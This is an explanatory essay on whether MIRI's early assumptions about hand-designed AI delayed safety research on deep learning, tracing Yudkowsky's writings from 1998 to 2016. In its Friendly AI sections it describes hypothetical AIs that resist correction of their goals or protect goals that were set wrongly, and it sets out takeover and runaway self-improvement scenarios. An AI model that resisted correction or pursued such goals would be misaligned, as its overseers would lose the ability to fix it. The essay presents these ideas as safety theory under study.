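# Did rationalist assumptions about AI delay safety research on deep learning?

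## The question and its background

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that studies and publicizes the danger of artificial intelligence (AI) more capable than people. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, years before universities or companies took up the subject. For roughly its first fifteen years, its researchers thought of AI as something people would design by hand, or as a mathematical ideal. Developers instead built AI from neural networks, programs whose inner workings are learned from data. Critics and defenders of the institute still disagree about whether its early assumptions held back AI safety, the research that aims to keep AI systems from doing serious harm.

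In November 2008 Yudkowsky published the essay *Logical or Connectionist AI?* on the blog Overcoming Bias ("connectionist" is an older word for AI that uses neural networks). Yudkowsky complained that neural networks were known as the daring new idea because of "a successful marketing campaign thirty goddamned years ago", and that they had been failing to produce real AI for about as long. In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which warns about superhuman AI made with "anything remotely like current techniques". Those techniques are based on neural networks. MIRI (2025) told its donors that winter that the book had reached number seven on the *New York Times* nonfiction list.

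The essay and the book do not flatly contradict each other. Yudkowsky's main target in 2008 was the claim to novelty, and he had a low opinion of the rival approach too. A person can also consistently doubt a technology and then fear it once it succeeds. In *More Was Possible*, a review of the book for the magazine *Asterisk*, Clara Collier (2025) objects that the technology changed completely between 2008 and 2025 while the core of MIRI's argument did not.

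### Three claims

Someone who thinks that the early assumptions did harm may mean any of these:

1. *Forecast error.* The institute and the people around it expected the wrong kind of AI.
2. *Misdirected effort.* Their research did not fit the AI that came.
3. *Delay.* Safety research on deep learning, the modern form of neural network, began later than it could have.

Forecast errors are the easiest to check, because people wrote down their expectations, which can be compared with what happened. But research can still be useful when the forecast behind it was wrong. Mathematics about how any good reasoner must behave might apply to neural networks as well as to hand-written programs, much as the laws of thermodynamics apply to engines that hadn't been built when physicists discovered the laws. Conversely, a group could predict neural networks correctly and still spend a decade on work that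 was no use for them, perhaps because the mathematics was more tractable or because its members thought networks too dangerous to advance.

Delay is harder to establish because it depends on what would have happened otherwise. Even if the institute did waste its effort, that delayed safety research on deep learning only if its researchers, or people who followed their lead, would have done such research sooner, and only if the networks of the time were good enough to learn from. If the networks of 2008 were too weak to reveal much about those of 2025, little useful research was lost in those years. Delay could also have happened without a forecasting error, since a community that foresaw the rise of deep learning might have avoided working on it for fear of speeding it up. If safety research did start late, other causes are possible, such as how few people anywhere worried about AI.

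### Neural networks and the alternatives

In ordinary software, a programmer writes the steps and the computer carries them out, like a cook following a recipe. Machine learning replaces the steps with examples, which helps with tasks too vague to write down step by step, such as recognizing what is in a photograph. The recipe comparison is from *They used physics to find patterns in information* (Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, 2024), a lay guide to the Nobel Prize in Physics that John Hopfield and Geoffrey Hinton won for work on neural networks.

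A neural network is a program made of many simple units joined by adjustable numbers, called weights. One of the simplest is the perceptron, which the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1957. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the results and a constant, and outputs "yes" if the total is above zero. With two inputs, it outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b > 0. To train it, one gives it an example with a known answer. If the output is right, the weights stay as they are. If it is wrong, the training procedure slightly adjusts every weight in the direction that would have made the output less wrong. The procedure then moves on to the next example.

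Some tasks are impossible for a perceptron, whatever its weights. One is answering yes only when exactly one of two inputs is on (1 for on, 0 for off). The two "yes" cases require w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. The two "no" cases, both off and both on, require b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, contradicting the first sum. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert pointed out this limit, among others, in 1969.

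The way out is to put further layers of units between input and output, and to have each unit do something besides adding, since a sum of sums is only another sum. But then it is no longer obvious which weight to blame for a mistake. Backpropagation solves that with calculus. One defines a number E that measures how wrong the output is. For each weight w, one works out the slope ∂E/∂w, which is how fast the error grows as that weight goes up, and then moves the weight a small step the opposite way:

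w(new) = w(old) − η · ∂E/∂w

Here η is a small number that sets the size of the step. The slopes for one layer can be computed from the slopes for the layer after it, so a single pass from the output back to the input gives all of them.

Deep learning is this procedure applied to networks with many layers, using large amounts of data and computing power. *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (AI Frontiers, 2025) describes how training a large model starts with billions of random weights, so its output is useless at first. After each example, the procedure adjusts every weight slightly, according to whether that weight made the correct answer more or less probable, and it repeats this billions of times. For a chatbot, most of the examples are stretches of text, and the correct answer is whatever came next. People choose the layout of the network, the data and the measure of error,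 but the weights are set by training and not by anyone's choice.

Symbolic AI is the older approach that neural networks displaced. Boden (2014), in *GOFAI*, explains that its nickname, "good old-fashioned AI", covers classical AI built on symbols, and warns against treating it as the whole of the field. In a symbolic program, people write down facts and rules. Given "Socrates is human" and "all humans are mortal", the program derives "Socrates is mortal" by a rule that preserves truth. An expert system, the commercial form of the idea, might hold thousands of rules that programmers collected from doctors or engineers. A person can read the program to see why it reached its answer. Its main weakness is that its symbols have no built-in connection to the world. The word "human" is only a label, and the program has none of the programmer's knowledge about humans unless somebody types it in.

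A Bayesian network consists of named quantities, arrows showing which ones influence which, and probabilities attached to the arrows. For example, an arrow might point from "rain" to "wet grass", with a 20 percent chance of rain, a 90 percent chance of wet grass if it rains and a 10 percent chance if it does not. Someone who sees wet grass can then compute the chance that it rained. The probability of rain with wet grass is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, and the probability of wet grass without rain is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, so the chance that it rained is 0.18 out of 0.26, or about 69 percent. A programmer can fill in the probabilities by hand or estimate them from data, and can prove from the axioms of probability that the calculation is right. In 2008, Yudkowsky used such networks as a counterexample to the idea that AI researchers had to choose between logic and neural networks.

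Minsky, who had done as much as anyone to discourage research on neural networks, also disliked the choice between neural networks and symbolic systems. He wrote in *Logical vs. Analogical* that purely numerical networks were inherently bad at reasoning and that purely symbolic systems had their own inherent deficiencies.

For safety, the important difference between these designs is how much a builder can know about the finished system. In *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov. Its engineers could have explained exactly what every number in the program meant, because they would not have put in a part without knowing what it did. No one can do this for the weights of a large neural network. Interpretability research tries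 to recover some of the meaning afterward, and Yudkowsky and Soares estimate that it has achieved less than a thousandth of the understanding that Deep Blue's makers had. They admit that they did not calculate this figure, and it is best taken as a strong opinion. Researchers in the field do not seriously dispute that the gap exists.

Interest in neural networks rose and fell several times. The perceptron raised high hopes, but by the end of the 1960s results like Minsky and Papert's had persuaded many researchers that networks would never be of use. Interest returned in the 1980s, partly because of backpropagation, and faded in the 1990s. In 2006 Hinton and three colleagues found a way to train a deep network one layer at a time, which gave its weights a better starting point. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Hinton used a deep network to cut the error rate in recognizing objects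 in photographs almost in half, and most researchers in computer vision switched to neural networks within a few years. Hopfield's 1982 network had 30 units and fewer than 500 adjustable numbers, according to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, while a large language model can have more than a trillion. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on deep neural networks.

### The institute and the community

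The *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* dates MIRI's founding to July 27, 2000. Yudkowsky set up the institute with Brian and Sabine Atkins to bring about smarter-than-human AI faster. According to MIRI's own history, he came to see between 2000 and 2003 that such an AI would not automatically share human values. The institute then turned to the problem of giving it good ones. Yudkowsky called this aim Friendly AI, meaning an AI whose goals stay good for people even as it rewrites itself.

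The Singularity Institute became MIRI in 2013, though Collier gives 2014. The institute's announcement, MIRI (2013), is dated January 30, 2013. The month before, a separate organization called Singularity University had bought the institute's annual conference, the Singularity Summit. As part of the deal, the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two organizations. MIRI's history page and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker that reviewed MIRI's work, also give 2013.

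How much technical research the institute did before then is less clear. MIRI told its donors in 2025 that technical research had been its main focus from 2000 until about 2022. Open Philanthropy believed that for several years the Singularity Institute mostly explained the problem, through public writing, conversations with influential thinkers and the Summit, and prioritized technical research only around the time it was renamed MIRI. That matters for the claim of misdirected effort, because there may have been little research to misdirect in the first decade. MIRI has also never been large. It spent between $5.4 million and $7.7 million a year from 2019 to 2024.

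The rationalist community consists of the readers and writers who gathered around the blogs Overcoming Bias and LessWrong from about 2006. Yudkowsky's essays on human reasoning, decision theory, morality and AI drew many of them in. The name comes from their shared aim of reasoning better by learning about common mistakes in human thinking and correcting for them. The community overlapped heavily with the institute, but many rationalists disagreed with Yudkowsky about AI or never worked on it. Collier, who belongs to the community, calls Yudkowsky "inarguably the founder of the field" of AI safety and thinks most people who work in it probably chose to because of him in some way. If that is even roughly true, the assumptions of one small nonprofit could have shaped the work of many more people.

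### Priors

Rationalists call such assumptions "priors". The word comes from the kind of calculation in the rain example, where the prior was the 20 percent chance of rain before anyone looked at the grass, and updating on the evidence raised it to 69 percent. Someone who began with a prior of 2 percent and saw the same wet grass would end up at about 16 percent. Both people would have done the arithmetic correctly, and more evidence would bring their estimates closer together.

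People use "prior" more loosely in conversation. A person's priors about AI are the assumptions they held before the evidence came in, usually without numerical probabilities, such as that intelligence would need a deep theory or that neural networks would not scale. Critics of a prior may mean that it was unreasonable given what people knew at the time, or that its holders failed to update their views when the evidence arrived. Collier makes the second criticism of Yudkowsky and Soares.

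A low opinion of neural networks was common in 2008, and Collier grants that mainstream AI researchers shared it. A computer scientist who took Princeton's introductory AI course that autumn recalls, in Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, that the lecture and the textbook made neural networks seem like a "backwater", and that many researchers had moved to methods with more elegant mathematics. That opinion was less common by 2015, three years after the image-recognition result.

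## 2000–2008: A mind designed by hand, and the case against neural networks

The Singularity Institute set out to build an AI, and planning began before the institute existed. In September 1998 Yudkowsky (1998), then about nineteen, sent a mailing list the first half of a manual called *Coding a Transhuman AI*. In May 2000, two months before co-founding the institute, Yudkowsky (2000) released version 2.0a and wrote that "the theory of general intelligence has arrived".

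The manual was about making a seed AI, a general-purpose program that "can understand and rewrite its own source code", as Yudkowsky put it in a notice for the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. A seed AI starts out less capable than a person. It improves one part of itself, uses that part to find the next improvement, and keeps going until it is far more capable than the program its makers wrote. The mathematician I. J. Good had called this kind of runaway improvement an intelligence explosion.

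### The plan and its dates

In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) wanted to create an intelligence greater than human, which he called the Singularity, by 2010, and by 2005 if possible. He set these deadlines because he thought that nanotechnology, the building of machines atom by atom, would soon let somebody wipe out the human race, and he wanted a superhuman AI in place first to prevent it.

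Yudkowsky's plan relied on the software industry. Starting with one or two full-time developers, the project would first create Flare, a new programming language, and Aicore, an open-source AI framework that volunteers could extend. Companies would use the framework to debug ordinary software, because Yudkowsky considered source code the natural environment for a machine mind. The money they saved would fund an industry that would improve the framework. Near the end, the institute would rent supercomputers to run what he called the Last Program.

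Yudkowsky also wrote that designing a seed AI would take a tremendous amount of original programming, and that earlier researchers had been wrong to hope for "a few simple reductive principles and a lot of hardware", or for simple principles and a lot of knowledge. He thought they had fallen for such theories because their computers were tiny and the theories implied that tiny computers would be enough. Today's language models combine one simple learning procedure with enormous amounts of text and hardware, which is close to the recipe he rejected. Events have contradicted this claim more directly than any of the institute's other early statements.

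Yudkowsky gave up much of the plan in less than a year. In 1999 he had thought a true mind was too complex for any single project with a realistic budget. After the institute opened in July 2000, he added a note calling much of the document obsolete. He now thought a private research team might be able to do the whole project with fewer resources because the theory of seed AI had improved, and he cited the second version of his own manual as evidence.

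In 2001, Yudkowsky expected the institute's "final stage AI" to "reach transhumanity sometime between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010". The AI policy researcher Ben Garfinkel quotes this forecast in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022) to argue against deferring to Yudkowsky, though he admits to picking unflattering examples. Yudkowsky later explained that his real guess had been 2008 to 2015, and that he had widened the range until the Singularity seemed unlikely to fall outside it. No Singularity had occurred by 2020. Yudkowsky has since asked readers to treat everything he wrote in 2001 or earlier as the work of a different person with the same name.

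The mistaken idea that a handful of people with the right theory could finish the job in about a decade is more telling than a missed date, which is weak evidence about neural networks. That idea also outlived the dates. Garfinkel quotes a recruiting page, online by 2005, in which Yudkowsky wrote that the project might get by with few people as long as they were brilliant, thanks to a theory deeper than anything he had published. Flare's documentation was similarly confident, promising that programmers would use the language to solve problems they could not realistically solve in any other. Garfinkel, who did not evaluate the technical work closely, sees little sign that any of it was useful for building AI.

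### Intelligence as a machine with many parts

*Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2002) is the fullest published version of the theory. Yudkowsky compared the parts of a mind to the heart, without which the rest of the body stops working. In his view, intelligence is a "supersystem" of specialized, interdependent parts, and an AI with only one or two of them would have no general intelligence, rather than a weak form of it.

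He sorted the parts into five levels. Code is the lowest. Sensory modalities, such as vision, come next, each with its own machinery for picking out features of the world. Concepts are built on the modalities, so the system can see and imagine "triangular" as well as use the word. Thoughts combine concepts into new structures, and deliberation arranges thoughts in sequence to solve a problem. Evolution had to add these layers one at a time, and each had to be useful immediately. A human designer could plan several at once and start with a crude version of them all, an "imbecilic" mind that then helps build itself.

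Yudkowsky blamed AI's failures up to then on "physics envy", the search for one simple principle that explains intelligence the way a few equations explain motion. He thought researchers would seize on a single feature of the mind, such as logic, parallelism or randomness, and expect everything else to follow from it. His own rule was that "the problem is always harder and deeper than it looks". This was an odd rule for someone whose institute expected to finish by about 2010.

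He made the same criticism of neural networks. He granted that they are "generically intelligent", meaning that people can train them on any problem where small changes lead steadily toward a solution, given enough computing power, but he did not consider them generally intelligent. He saw a network as a stand-alone tool, possibly useful for getting the early stages of a larger system going. He gave too little attention to the role of computing power. If the range of problems networks can solve depends on computing power, that range grows as computers improve, and there is no obvious point short of general intelligence where it must stop.

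Yudkowsky was harsher about the symbolic tradition. Semantic networks, which store knowledge as labeled points joined by labeled lines, were simple enough to write out on paper, and he called them "poisonous" to AI research. But he admired Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat had written around 1980. Its rules of thumb could modify one another and themselves, and it had produced new results in game-playing and chip design. Yudkowsky considered it the best existing example of a seed AI and found it strange that other researchers had hardly reused its design.

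### Friendly AI

In September 2000, Yudkowsky paused his revision of the manual to write a small companion paper on how to make a seed AI benevolent. Eight months later, he reported in *"Friendly AI" appears at last!* (2001) that the paper had reached 740 kilobytes, twice as long as everything else in the manual. The official version, *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, came out in June 2001.

Yudkowsky judged an AI's friendliness by its behavior, and he meant the term to cover systems that had improved far past the human level. He therefore ruled out solutions that depend on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs. He wrote that such tricks might work for a while but would fail utterly in the long run.

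The remaining problem was the AI's own goals. Yudkowsky used the now-standard example of an AI asked to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. It turns the solar system into computers to get the answer, and everyone dies. Skeptics told such stories to show that any definition of "friendly" would have loopholes. Yudkowsky answered that the story alarms people only because they recognize the outcome as unfriendly. If an AI fully understood whatever people use to make that judgment, its makers might not need a rule without loopholes.

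Most of the technical proposals in the book follow from this. In what Yudkowsky called external reference semantics, the AI treats its programmers' description of Friendliness as evidence about its goal rather than as the definition of it. The goal exists outside the program, and the programmers are trying, with errors, to describe it. Suppose they type "never deceive anyone" and later correct it to "never deceive anyone, except in games". An AI whose goal is the first sentence has a reason to resist the correction, because following the second would make it do worse by the first. An AI that treats both sentences as evidence about the same goal can accept the correction as new information. This was a serious attempt to solve a problem that safety researchers still work on, how to get an AI to accept correction. But the design was for a program that did not exist, and its terms (goals, beliefs,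 evidence) correspond to identifiable parts of a program only if somebody has built it that way.

*Creating Friendly AI* treats computing power as a danger. According to Alex_Altair's wiki summary of the same name, Yudkowsky thought that a Friendly AI requires good architecture and deep understanding, while programmers with little understanding could brute-force an unfriendly one on a powerful enough machine. Faster computers would therefore make AI easier without making Friendly AI easier to the same degree, which is a fairly good description of the situation safety researchers now say they are in. In 1999 Yudkowsky had dismissed simple principles and a lot of hardware. By 2001 he accepted brute force as a possible route to AI, as long as someone had enough of it, but he did not plan for it.

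*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) discussed what goal a superhuman AI should have. It began with a person who wants a diamond and picks box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. In a sense the person wants box B, and Yudkowsky called this the person's volition. He proposed that the AI should work out the volition of humanity as a whole, meaning what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and had grown up further together. It should act only where those wishes agree.

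He also divided Friendly AI into three problems: keeping a well-specified goal unchanged in a system that modifies itself, choosing something nice for the AI to do, and finding a framework for stating the goal that would not wipe out humanity by accident. He considered the third problem the hard one. He thought the first was fairly straightforward in theory, but the institute later did years of mathematical work on it.

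### Why the design had to be transparent

Keeping the goal unchanged is the part of the theory that made neural networks unacceptable. Yudkowsky never laid the whole argument out in one place, but the pieces are in *Creating Friendly AI* and in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, his chapter in a 2008 Oxford University Press volume on global catastrophes. Together they come to this:

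1. Somebody will eventually build a program that can improve its own design, and the program will become far more capable than its makers.
2. From then on, the makers cannot count on being able to control it or switch it off.
3. What happens to people will therefore depend on what the AI is trying to achieve.
4. The AI will rewrite itself many times, so its goal has to survive all of the rewrites.
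5. Tests cannot establish that it will, because the AI that matters is a later and more capable one than any that people have tested.
6. The makers must therefore be able to tell from the design that the goal will last, and for that they need to know what the goal is and which parts of the program carry it.

If each rewrite independently has a 99.9 percent chance of leaving the goal intact, the chance that the original goal remains is about 37 percent after 1,000 rewrites and less than 0.005 percent after 10,000. For a 99 percent chance of keeping it through 10,000 rewrites, the failure rate per rewrite has to be about one in a million. Nobody gets that reliability by watching a program and finding its behavior satisfactory. Engineers sometimes get it by proof, for instance when they verify the arithmetic circuits of a computer chip, and a proof needs an exact statement of what the design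 is and what it should do.

The AI would share its makers' interest in preserving its goals. Yudkowsky's usual illustration was Gandhi, who does not want to kill people. If somebody offered him a pill that would make him want to, he would refuse it, because he can foresee that people would die. An AI that wants to benefit people has the same reason to reject a rewrite that would stop it from wanting to. But it might fail to preserve its goal, and if the programmers got the goal slightly wrong at the start, the AI would protect the wrong goal just as carefully.

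The conclusion follows from the premises, and it is very demanding. The weakest step is probably the inference that many rewrites require near-perfect reliability, which assumes that errors accumulate uncorrected. An AI that kept a trustworthy record of its original purpose could check each new version against it and undo bad changes, so the failure rates would not simply multiply. Yudkowsky's 2001 design in *Creating Friendly AI* included an external reference meant to do something like this, so it was more forgiving than his 2008 standard, which called for self-improvement that would "precisely preserve a stable optimization target".

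The second premise is also disputable. If AI improves over years in many organizations, people may be able to examine and fix one generation before the next arrives, so the makers' knowledge of the first version matters less. Robin Hanson held a similar view.

### What Yudkowsky held against neural networks

In 2007 and 2008 Yudkowsky criticized neural networks on two grounds, often in the same essay. He predicted that nobody would get real AI any time soon by imitating the brain without understanding it, and he argued that if somebody did, the result could not be made safe. Either claim could be right even if the other was wrong.

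The prediction came from his low opinion of arguments by analogy. In *The "Outside the Box" Box* (2007) he made fun of people outside AI who, when asked for a brilliant new idea, always say neural networks, on the grounds that they work just like the human brain. In *Failure by Analogy* (2008) he asked why anyone should compare a network to a human brain rather than an earthworm's, which also consists of neurons working in parallel. He wrote that a network trained by backpropagation resembled biology about as much as "a voodoo doll resembles its victim". He suggested that brains may work so well because of the selection pressure that went into their design, and that being made of neurons has little to do with it.

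Yudkowsky's argument holds up as a criticism of bad reasoning, because a program's resemblance to a brain is no evidence that it will think like one. But the resemblance is no evidence against the program either, and the best reason to expect progress had nothing to do with brains. Networks got better when people gave them more layers, data and computing power. Few people had strong evidence of this in 2008, and Yudkowsky wasn't arguing with those who did.

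*Artificial Mysterious Intelligence* (2008) contains a dialogue with an enthusiast who loves neural networks because they solve problems and nobody knows how. Yudkowsky replies that ignorance is a fact about the person who has it, so it cannot be what makes the network work. When the enthusiast suggests copying a human brain neuron by neuron, Yudkowsky answers that it is hard to build a flying machine knowing only that birds somehow fly. Its builders need the concept of lift, and once they have it, the machine does not have to look like a bird. He adds that even if the brain-copying project succeeded, its builders would have no grounds for expecting a good outcome. He repeated the point about ignorance in his 2011 debate with Hanson, complaining of a "mysterian tendency" in people who are impressed by networks they do not understand.

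Yudkowsky gave no date or probability for the prediction. In *Logical or Connectionist AI?* he said that the thirty-year failure of neural networks to produce real AI did not by itself support any particular conclusion. But when a commenter using the name Marvin Minsky defended the book *Perceptrons*, Yudkowsky replied that he was "no fan of neurons" and that this might be clearer from his other posts, which it is. Someone who read all of these essays in 2008 would have concluded that neural networks were a poor bet, and would have been surprised by their success in 2012.

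Yudkowsky's objection in the Oxford chapter is more careful. He wrote that neural networks are opaque because the user has no idea how the network reaches its decisions, and that nobody can easily change this afterward because the people who developed the technique were not thinking about the long-term problems of Friendly AI. He also criticized evolutionary programming, in which the computer makes random changes to a population of programs and keeps the ones that score best. The resulting code does what one asked, most of the time, in the circumstances one tested, but it may also do something else. Neither technique could provide what the goal-preservation argument requires.

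To show what can go wrong with a trained network, he told a story about the US Army. In the story, researchers trained a network to spot camouflaged tanks in photographs of forest, and it did well on photographs it had not seen. The Pentagon then found that the network did no better than chance. All the pictures with tanks had been taken on cloudy days, and the network had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. The story is probably a legend, but researchers have since documented many real cases of this kind of failure.

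A more serious example concerned goals. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, then making the result the basic values of more powerful machines. Hibbard was also one of the first outside critics of *Creating Friendly AI*. His first complaint, which Yudkowsky (2003) answered on two mailing lists, was that the institute underrated the political process. Yudkowsky replied to the happiness proposal in the Oxford chapter, arguing that a network trained to separate smiling faces from frowning ones might respond just as strongly to a microscopic picture of a smiley face. The difference would never come up during training, because the machine could not make microscopic smiley faces. A superintelligence could, and might fill the galaxy with them. This part of the case requires only a learned goal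 and a change of circumstances, not self-rewriting code or proof, so it applies to deep learning with little adjustment.

Yudkowsky compared the situation to the Y2K problem, when programmers who had stored years as two digits left an expensive repair job for later generations. In his "nightmare scenario", the world ends up with mature, powerful, public AI techniques that combine to make unfriendly AI but can't be used to make Friendly AI without redoing three decades of work. In this scenario, opaque methods succeed, so the chapter is not a forecast that neural networks would fail, and it would be unfair to treat the success of deep learning as a refutation of it.

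It matters for the claim of delay that Yudkowsky held both views at once. Someone who thinks neural networks will probably succeed and be dangerous has an obvious reason to study how to make them safer, but someone who thinks they probably won't succeed, and couldn't be made safe if they did, has no such reason. The belief that they couldn't be made safe depends on his remark that nobody can easily make networks less opaque, which is a prediction about how far interpretability research could get. Yudkowsky offered no evidence for it beyond the history of the technique, and nobody had tried very hard to make networks easier to interpret.

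### What he expected instead

He did not support symbolic AI either. In *Artificial Addition* (2007) he imagined a world in which people can do sums but don't know how they do them, and experts try to build a machine that adds. Some of them, who stand for symbolic AI, type in facts one by one, such as that seven plus six is thirteen, and plan to keep going until the database is large enough. Others want to train a network on examples, evolve an adder by trial and error, or simulate the neurons of someone doing a sum. He saw all of these approaches, including symbolic AI, as attempts to get around not knowing what addition is. Somebody who did know would write a very short program.

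He wanted a design that its makers understood, and he didn't object to neurons as such. *Logical or Connectionist AI?* describes a robot he liked that ran on a network of about twenty neurons. Its builders had studied the biology in detail, given every neuron its own name and equation, and knew how the network worked.

He was vaguer about the design than he had been in 2002. In the 2008 essays he mostly dropped the five levels in favor of probability theory and decision theory, with Bayesian networks as the model to follow. He seems to have expected that intelligence, once understood, would turn out to be compact in the way that addition is. This was a considerable shift, since he had earlier accused the field of physics envy, but he does not appear to have remarked on it. In both positions, he assumed that a person has to understand the mind before building it. Neither allowed for deep learning,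 in which people understand the short training procedure but not the mind that comes out of it.

### The debate with Hanson

Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, wrote for Overcoming Bias alongside Yudkowsky, and in November and December 2008 they argued there about the intelligence explosion. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects the posts and a transcript of a live debate in June 2011 at Jane Street Capital, a trading firm. ("Foom" is the community's word for a very fast explosion.) They disagreed about where new abilities come from. Yudkowsky thought that a small team with a few deep insights could pull ahead of everyone else. Hanson thought that progress came from a large accumulated stock of small improvements and knowledge, and that no small team could outpace the rest of the world, whose work it relied on.

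Hanson opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which asks investors for money to improve a set of tools. It plans to keep using the tools to improve themselves, in secret, until it can take over most industries. His closest real example was Douglas Engelbart, who understood by 1962 that computers were unusually good at helping people improve computers. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the public the first mouse, along with hypertext and video conferencing. The team had a head start and self-improving tools, but it did not come close to taking over any industry. It lost its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson's explanation was that a few key insights are not enough to make useful tools, which also need "thousands of small insights" that build up in a large community of makers and users.

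Yudkowsky thought that Engelbart's better tools made his team only somewhat more productive because they left the team's brains unchanged. Yudkowsky (2008) wrote in *True Sources of Disagreement* that in all of economic history "we never pry open the black box" and enlarge the brain, redesign its software or speed it up. An AI that improves its own thinking does all three. As a precedent, he cited the modest change in brain design between apes and humans, which gave humans control of the planet.

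The best-known line from the debate is Yudkowsky's "a brain in a box in a basement". In this scenario, a programming team much like those that existed at the time finds some deep new insights, adds them to what other scientists have published, works in the basement for a while and produces an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Garfinkel quotes the line as part of the 2008 debate, but it is from 2011. The book prints it in the Jane Street transcript, and the *Partial Transcript of the Hanson-Yudkowsky June 2011 Debate*, which a LessWrong reader made from the recording, places it seven and a half minutes in. Yudkowsky said he had stolen the phrase from somebody else. The later date makes the line more damaging to him, if anything, because he was still describing the future this way a year before neural networks took over computer vision.

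At Jane Street he argued that a few insights would be enough. Human DNA holds about 750 megabytes, most of it junk, and its 30,000 or so genes have to specify the entire body, so he concluded that the brain's design must be simpler than that of Windows Vista. He had also looked through an encyclopedia of cognitive science and Judea Pearl's book on probabilistic reasoning, and asked himself how many more insights of that size were missing. His answer was about ten, "definitely not one", and probably not a hundred. He admitted that this was one of his more intuitive arguments. In the same debate he said he expected the first AI that really worked to run on a two-gigahertz processor, an ordinary computer of the time.

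The point about DNA is a good one, but it also supports learning from data. If the genome is too small to contain the contents of an adult mind, they must come from elsewhere, and in humans they come from years of experience. A short program that learns from a great deal of data would fit the evidence just as well as a short program that reasons cleverly from the start.

Hanson pressed almost exactly this objection under the heading of architecture versus content. He compared a mind to New York. A city planner could list everything wrong with its streets and subways and design a better city in the desert, but people would not move there, because New York's power comes from how much is already in it. Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, had drawn the same conclusion from his own work and turned from self-modifying programs to Cyc, an attempt to type common knowledge into a computer by hand. Yudkowsky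 answered that chimpanzees have nearly the same brain architecture as people and plenty of content of their own, but do not do better than humans in any branch of science.

Yudkowsky and Hanson also disagreed about hardware and cooperation. Yudkowsky said creating AI was not a matter of throwing "warm computers" at the problem. He pointed out that AI projects mostly wrote their own code and took little from one another, more like separate species than like companies in an economy. Hanson replied that an industry would develop common standards once there was money in it, as car makers did, and that a team working alone in a basement would fall behind the teams that shared. Garfinkel thinks Hanson's view fits the last decade better, because progress has taken huge amounts of computing power and data.

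Hanson had not predicted deep learning, though. He expected the content of human minds to get into machines through whole-brain emulation, in which engineers scan a brain in fine detail and run a model of it on a computer. He conceded that this could produce something like Yudkowsky's scenario, because an emulation would not work at all until it was right, and then it would work as well as a person. If computing were cheap at that point, whoever got there first could suddenly make a great many copies. Neither man proposed that a machine might learn what people know by reading what they had written.

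Hanson and Yudkowsky were also closer on policy than their argument suggests. The institute had to choose between working out the theory of a safe mind in private and engaging with the methods everyone else was using. The basement scenario favors private work, because only the winning team's design matters. In the future Hanson expected, the winning design would belong to a whole industry, and safety would have to work for whatever that industry used. Yet Hanson did not tell the institute to change course. He told the audience that there was a small chance Yudkowsky was right, that somebody ought to work on that possibility, and that Yudkowsky looked like a good candidate. The audience had favored Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate. Afterward, by Hanson's count, it favored Hanson by 33 to 32.

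## 2009–2016: The mathematics of idealized agents

The institute never built its seed AI. From about 2009, Yudkowsky and a small group of mathematicians and programmers, several of whom had met through LessWrong, turned to the more abstract question of how a perfect reasoner and decision-maker would behave. MIRI later called this work agent foundations. Much of the early work appeared in blog posts about decision theory, and formal papers followed after the institute became MIRI in 2013. MIRI introduced its research agenda in *Our new technical research agenda overview* (December 23, 2014) and presented the best-known result in *New paper* (September 2016). Six months before that result, AlphaGo, a program the AI company DeepMind had built on deep neural networks, beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. MIRI's researchers knew about deep learning, but they thought other work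 had to come first.

### The case for theory first

Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, wanted an agent that reliably pursues its goals, a way to give it good goals, and a way to keep it cooperative while its programmers fix their mistakes. They thought reliability offered the most questions that researchers could start on immediately.

Their argument began with the limits of testing. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a form of the evolutionary programming that Yudkowsky had criticized, to produce an oscillator, a circuit that generates a regular signal. Instead of generating a signal, one successful circuit used the tracks on its circuit board as a radio antenna and amplified a signal from nearby computers. Testing the algorithm on a simulated board without radio waves would have given no warning of this. Soares and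 Fallenstein expected a system smarter than its makers to produce many more such surprises. They wanted the makers to know exactly what problem the system should solve, and why this program should solve it. Nobody can explain why a program works before it exists, but people could start defining the problem in 2014.

Soares and Fallenstein took computer chess as their model. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay about the Mechanical Turk, a supposed chess-playing machine with a man hidden inside. Poe suspected the trick, partly because he thought no machine could play chess. He argued that each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, whereas nothing in a chess position forces a particular move. In 1950 the mathematician Claude Shannon explained that a machine could in principle list every legal move, every reply to each move, and so on to the end of the game, then work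 backward from the final positions to find the best move. No computer can finish that list for chess, but a programmer who understands the idea knows what a practical program has to approximate. Soares and Fallenstein wanted to know what a practical program for general intelligence would have to approximate.

The comparison works less well for neural networks. Deep Blue's engineers wrote its search themselves, so they could make it approximate Shannon's. People who train a neural network do not choose the algorithm it ends up running, so they cannot simply design it to approximate the ideal one.

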